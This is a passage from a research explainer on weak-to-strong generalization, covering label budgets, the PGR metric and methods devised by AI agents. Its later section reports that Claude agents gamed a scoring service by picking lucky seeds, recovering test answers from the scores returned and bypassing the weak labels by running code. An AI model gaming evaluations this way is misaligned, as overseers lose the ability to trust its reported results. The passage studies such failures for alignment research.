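| $4,097 | 87 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 0% |

With a small budget, buying only weak labels was best, because the few affordable clean labels would have taught the student little. At $257, the best mix was about 1,200 weak labels and 135 clean ones, which splits the money almost evenly. At $4,097, buying only clean labels was best.

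The confidence loss did not improve on the basic procedure at any budget. Putting two weakly labeled examples in the prompt helped by up to 5 points. Choosing uncertain examples for clean labeling gained 2 points at a budget of $257, but that is only about one standard deviation, so confirming the gain would take more runs.

These budgets leave out the 8,000 clean labels used to train the supervisor. At the same price, those labels would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. The omission makes sense if the small model stands in for cheap human labelers, but a developer who had 8,000 clean labels could train the student on them directly.

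Larger students also seem to need fewer clean labels. On MMLU, 1,024 clean examples did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but 256 elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten, although Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier training may have made this task unusually easy. If the trend holds, a weak-to-strong method for a very capable student has to compete with training on a handful of clean labels.

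### Comparing with the student before fine-tuning

PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy, so it can be positive even when fine-tuning has made the student worse. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles, the pretrained student solves 45%, and the same student solves 40% after weak-to-strong training. If the ceiling is 60%, PGR is 0.5, even though training lowered the student's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

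In 2023 experiments on chess, some students trained with much weaker supervisors did worse than the untuned model. Reports should therefore give the untuned student's accuracy beside every PGR, and should measure it with a carefully chosen prompt, because a poor prompt would make the gain from training look larger.

### Answers seen in pretraining

The untuned student's performance also suggests how much of a task pretraining has already covered. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by prompting models with five correctly labeled examples. For the largest models, prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so their knowledge of those tasks was fairly easy to bring out. Even with weak labels in the prompt, prompting matched or beat naive fine-tuning for the largest students, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

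The models had probably seen answers to many of the benchmark questions in pretraining. No one could have written answers to problems that only a superhuman model can solve, so the model would have to work them out itself, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit.

This limit probably favors methods that rely on the student's own answers. A confidence loss works well if the student already learned the right answer in pretraining and the weak labels only have to show which question is being asked. The problem is harder to rule out with newer students, because all 22 language datasets were public by 2020 and a recent model may have trained on the test questions. Better tests would use questions written after the student's training cutoff, or tasks such as the ImageNet experiment, whose students had never seen class labels.

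### Students that are poor imitators

Future students may also predict human mistakes much better than today's students predict those of a small language model, so a method may succeed on the benchmark partly because its student would not have copied many errors anyway. For example, the confidence loss recovered very little of the gap when the weak label was included in the prompt, which made the errors easy to copy. That test is extreme. Researchers could also use label sets with equal error rates, as Burns and colleagues did, and report how quickly a method's gain shrinks as the errors become easier to learn.

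A higher score on the same datasets cannot remove either limit. EleutherAI therefore argues that weak-to-strong training is not a complete solution for supervising superhuman models. Even if a model generalizes as intended, someone has to verify this with a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human judgment.

### Methods devised by AI agents

Automated research makes these checks more important, because software agents can try far more variants than people can. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR on chat preferences. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed methods, trained models and submitted predictions to a scoring service that returned the PGR. The best method reached 0.97. Several others resemble older noisy-label methods.

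| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | finds a pattern in the student's activations that gives consistent answers when the two replies change places, favors weak labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student to be confident and consistent | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | combines each weak label with the pretrained student's view, according to the supervisor's estimated reliability on such examples | 0.78 |
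| Neighborhood selection | keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's representation, using a probe and neighboring examples, among other signals | 0.75 |
| Confident labels first | trains on the supervisor's more confident half, then on all the labels at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Adaptive smoothing | has the student relabel the data, then softens labels on which its loss fell little during training | 0.62 |

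The posterior method addresses instance-dependent noise directly. If $\tilde y$ is the weak label and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the pretrained student gives to answer $y$, the new label is

$$P(y\mid\tilde y,x)\;\propto\;P(\tilde y\mid y,x)\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the supervisor labels reply A as better, but the student gives A only a 0.3 probability of being better. On examples where the supervisor chooses A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better, the updated probability of A is 0.79, so the method keeps the weak label. On examples where those rates are 80% and 60%, the updated probability is 0.36, so the method changes the label to B. The method estimates these rates without clean labels, so its corrections depend heavily on the student's initial predictions. It gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4, where those predictions were too weak to correct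 many labels.

The scores in the table are probably too high. Wen and colleagues say the test set was in effect a validation set, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Some agents repeatedly selected lucky random seeds, and some recovered test answers from the scores they received. On the mathematics and coding data, agents also got the right answers without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge, for example by running the code. Limiting the number of submissions prevented such exploits only when the limit was very strict. The human baseline of 0.23 also came from less tuning, which makes the comparison unequal.

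Wen and colleagues therefore moved two of the methods to the mathematics and coding data, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to The Decoder, compared with about 0.2 for most baselines. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the pretrained student's own predictions were much worse. Testing on harder examples of the same task would not have been enough, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test sets.

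Other work on research agents has found similar problems. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of 72 trials, but 8 of those 10 were on one dataset about emotions in text. In *AIRA_2* (2026), agents that evaluated their own work did best early in the search and then got worse on the test data. A different evaluation procedure removed this decline.

The follow-up study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) builds the separation into its design. In it, agents developed training methods against ten problems such as deception and flattery. According to Anthropic, each problem had one group of benchmarks for developing the method, another for testing whether the gain carried over, and a third for detecting any loss of general ability. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect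 safety score, a measure similar to PGR but with perfection as the ceiling. They also outscored 28 human safety researchers, but Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their submissions after seeing a score.
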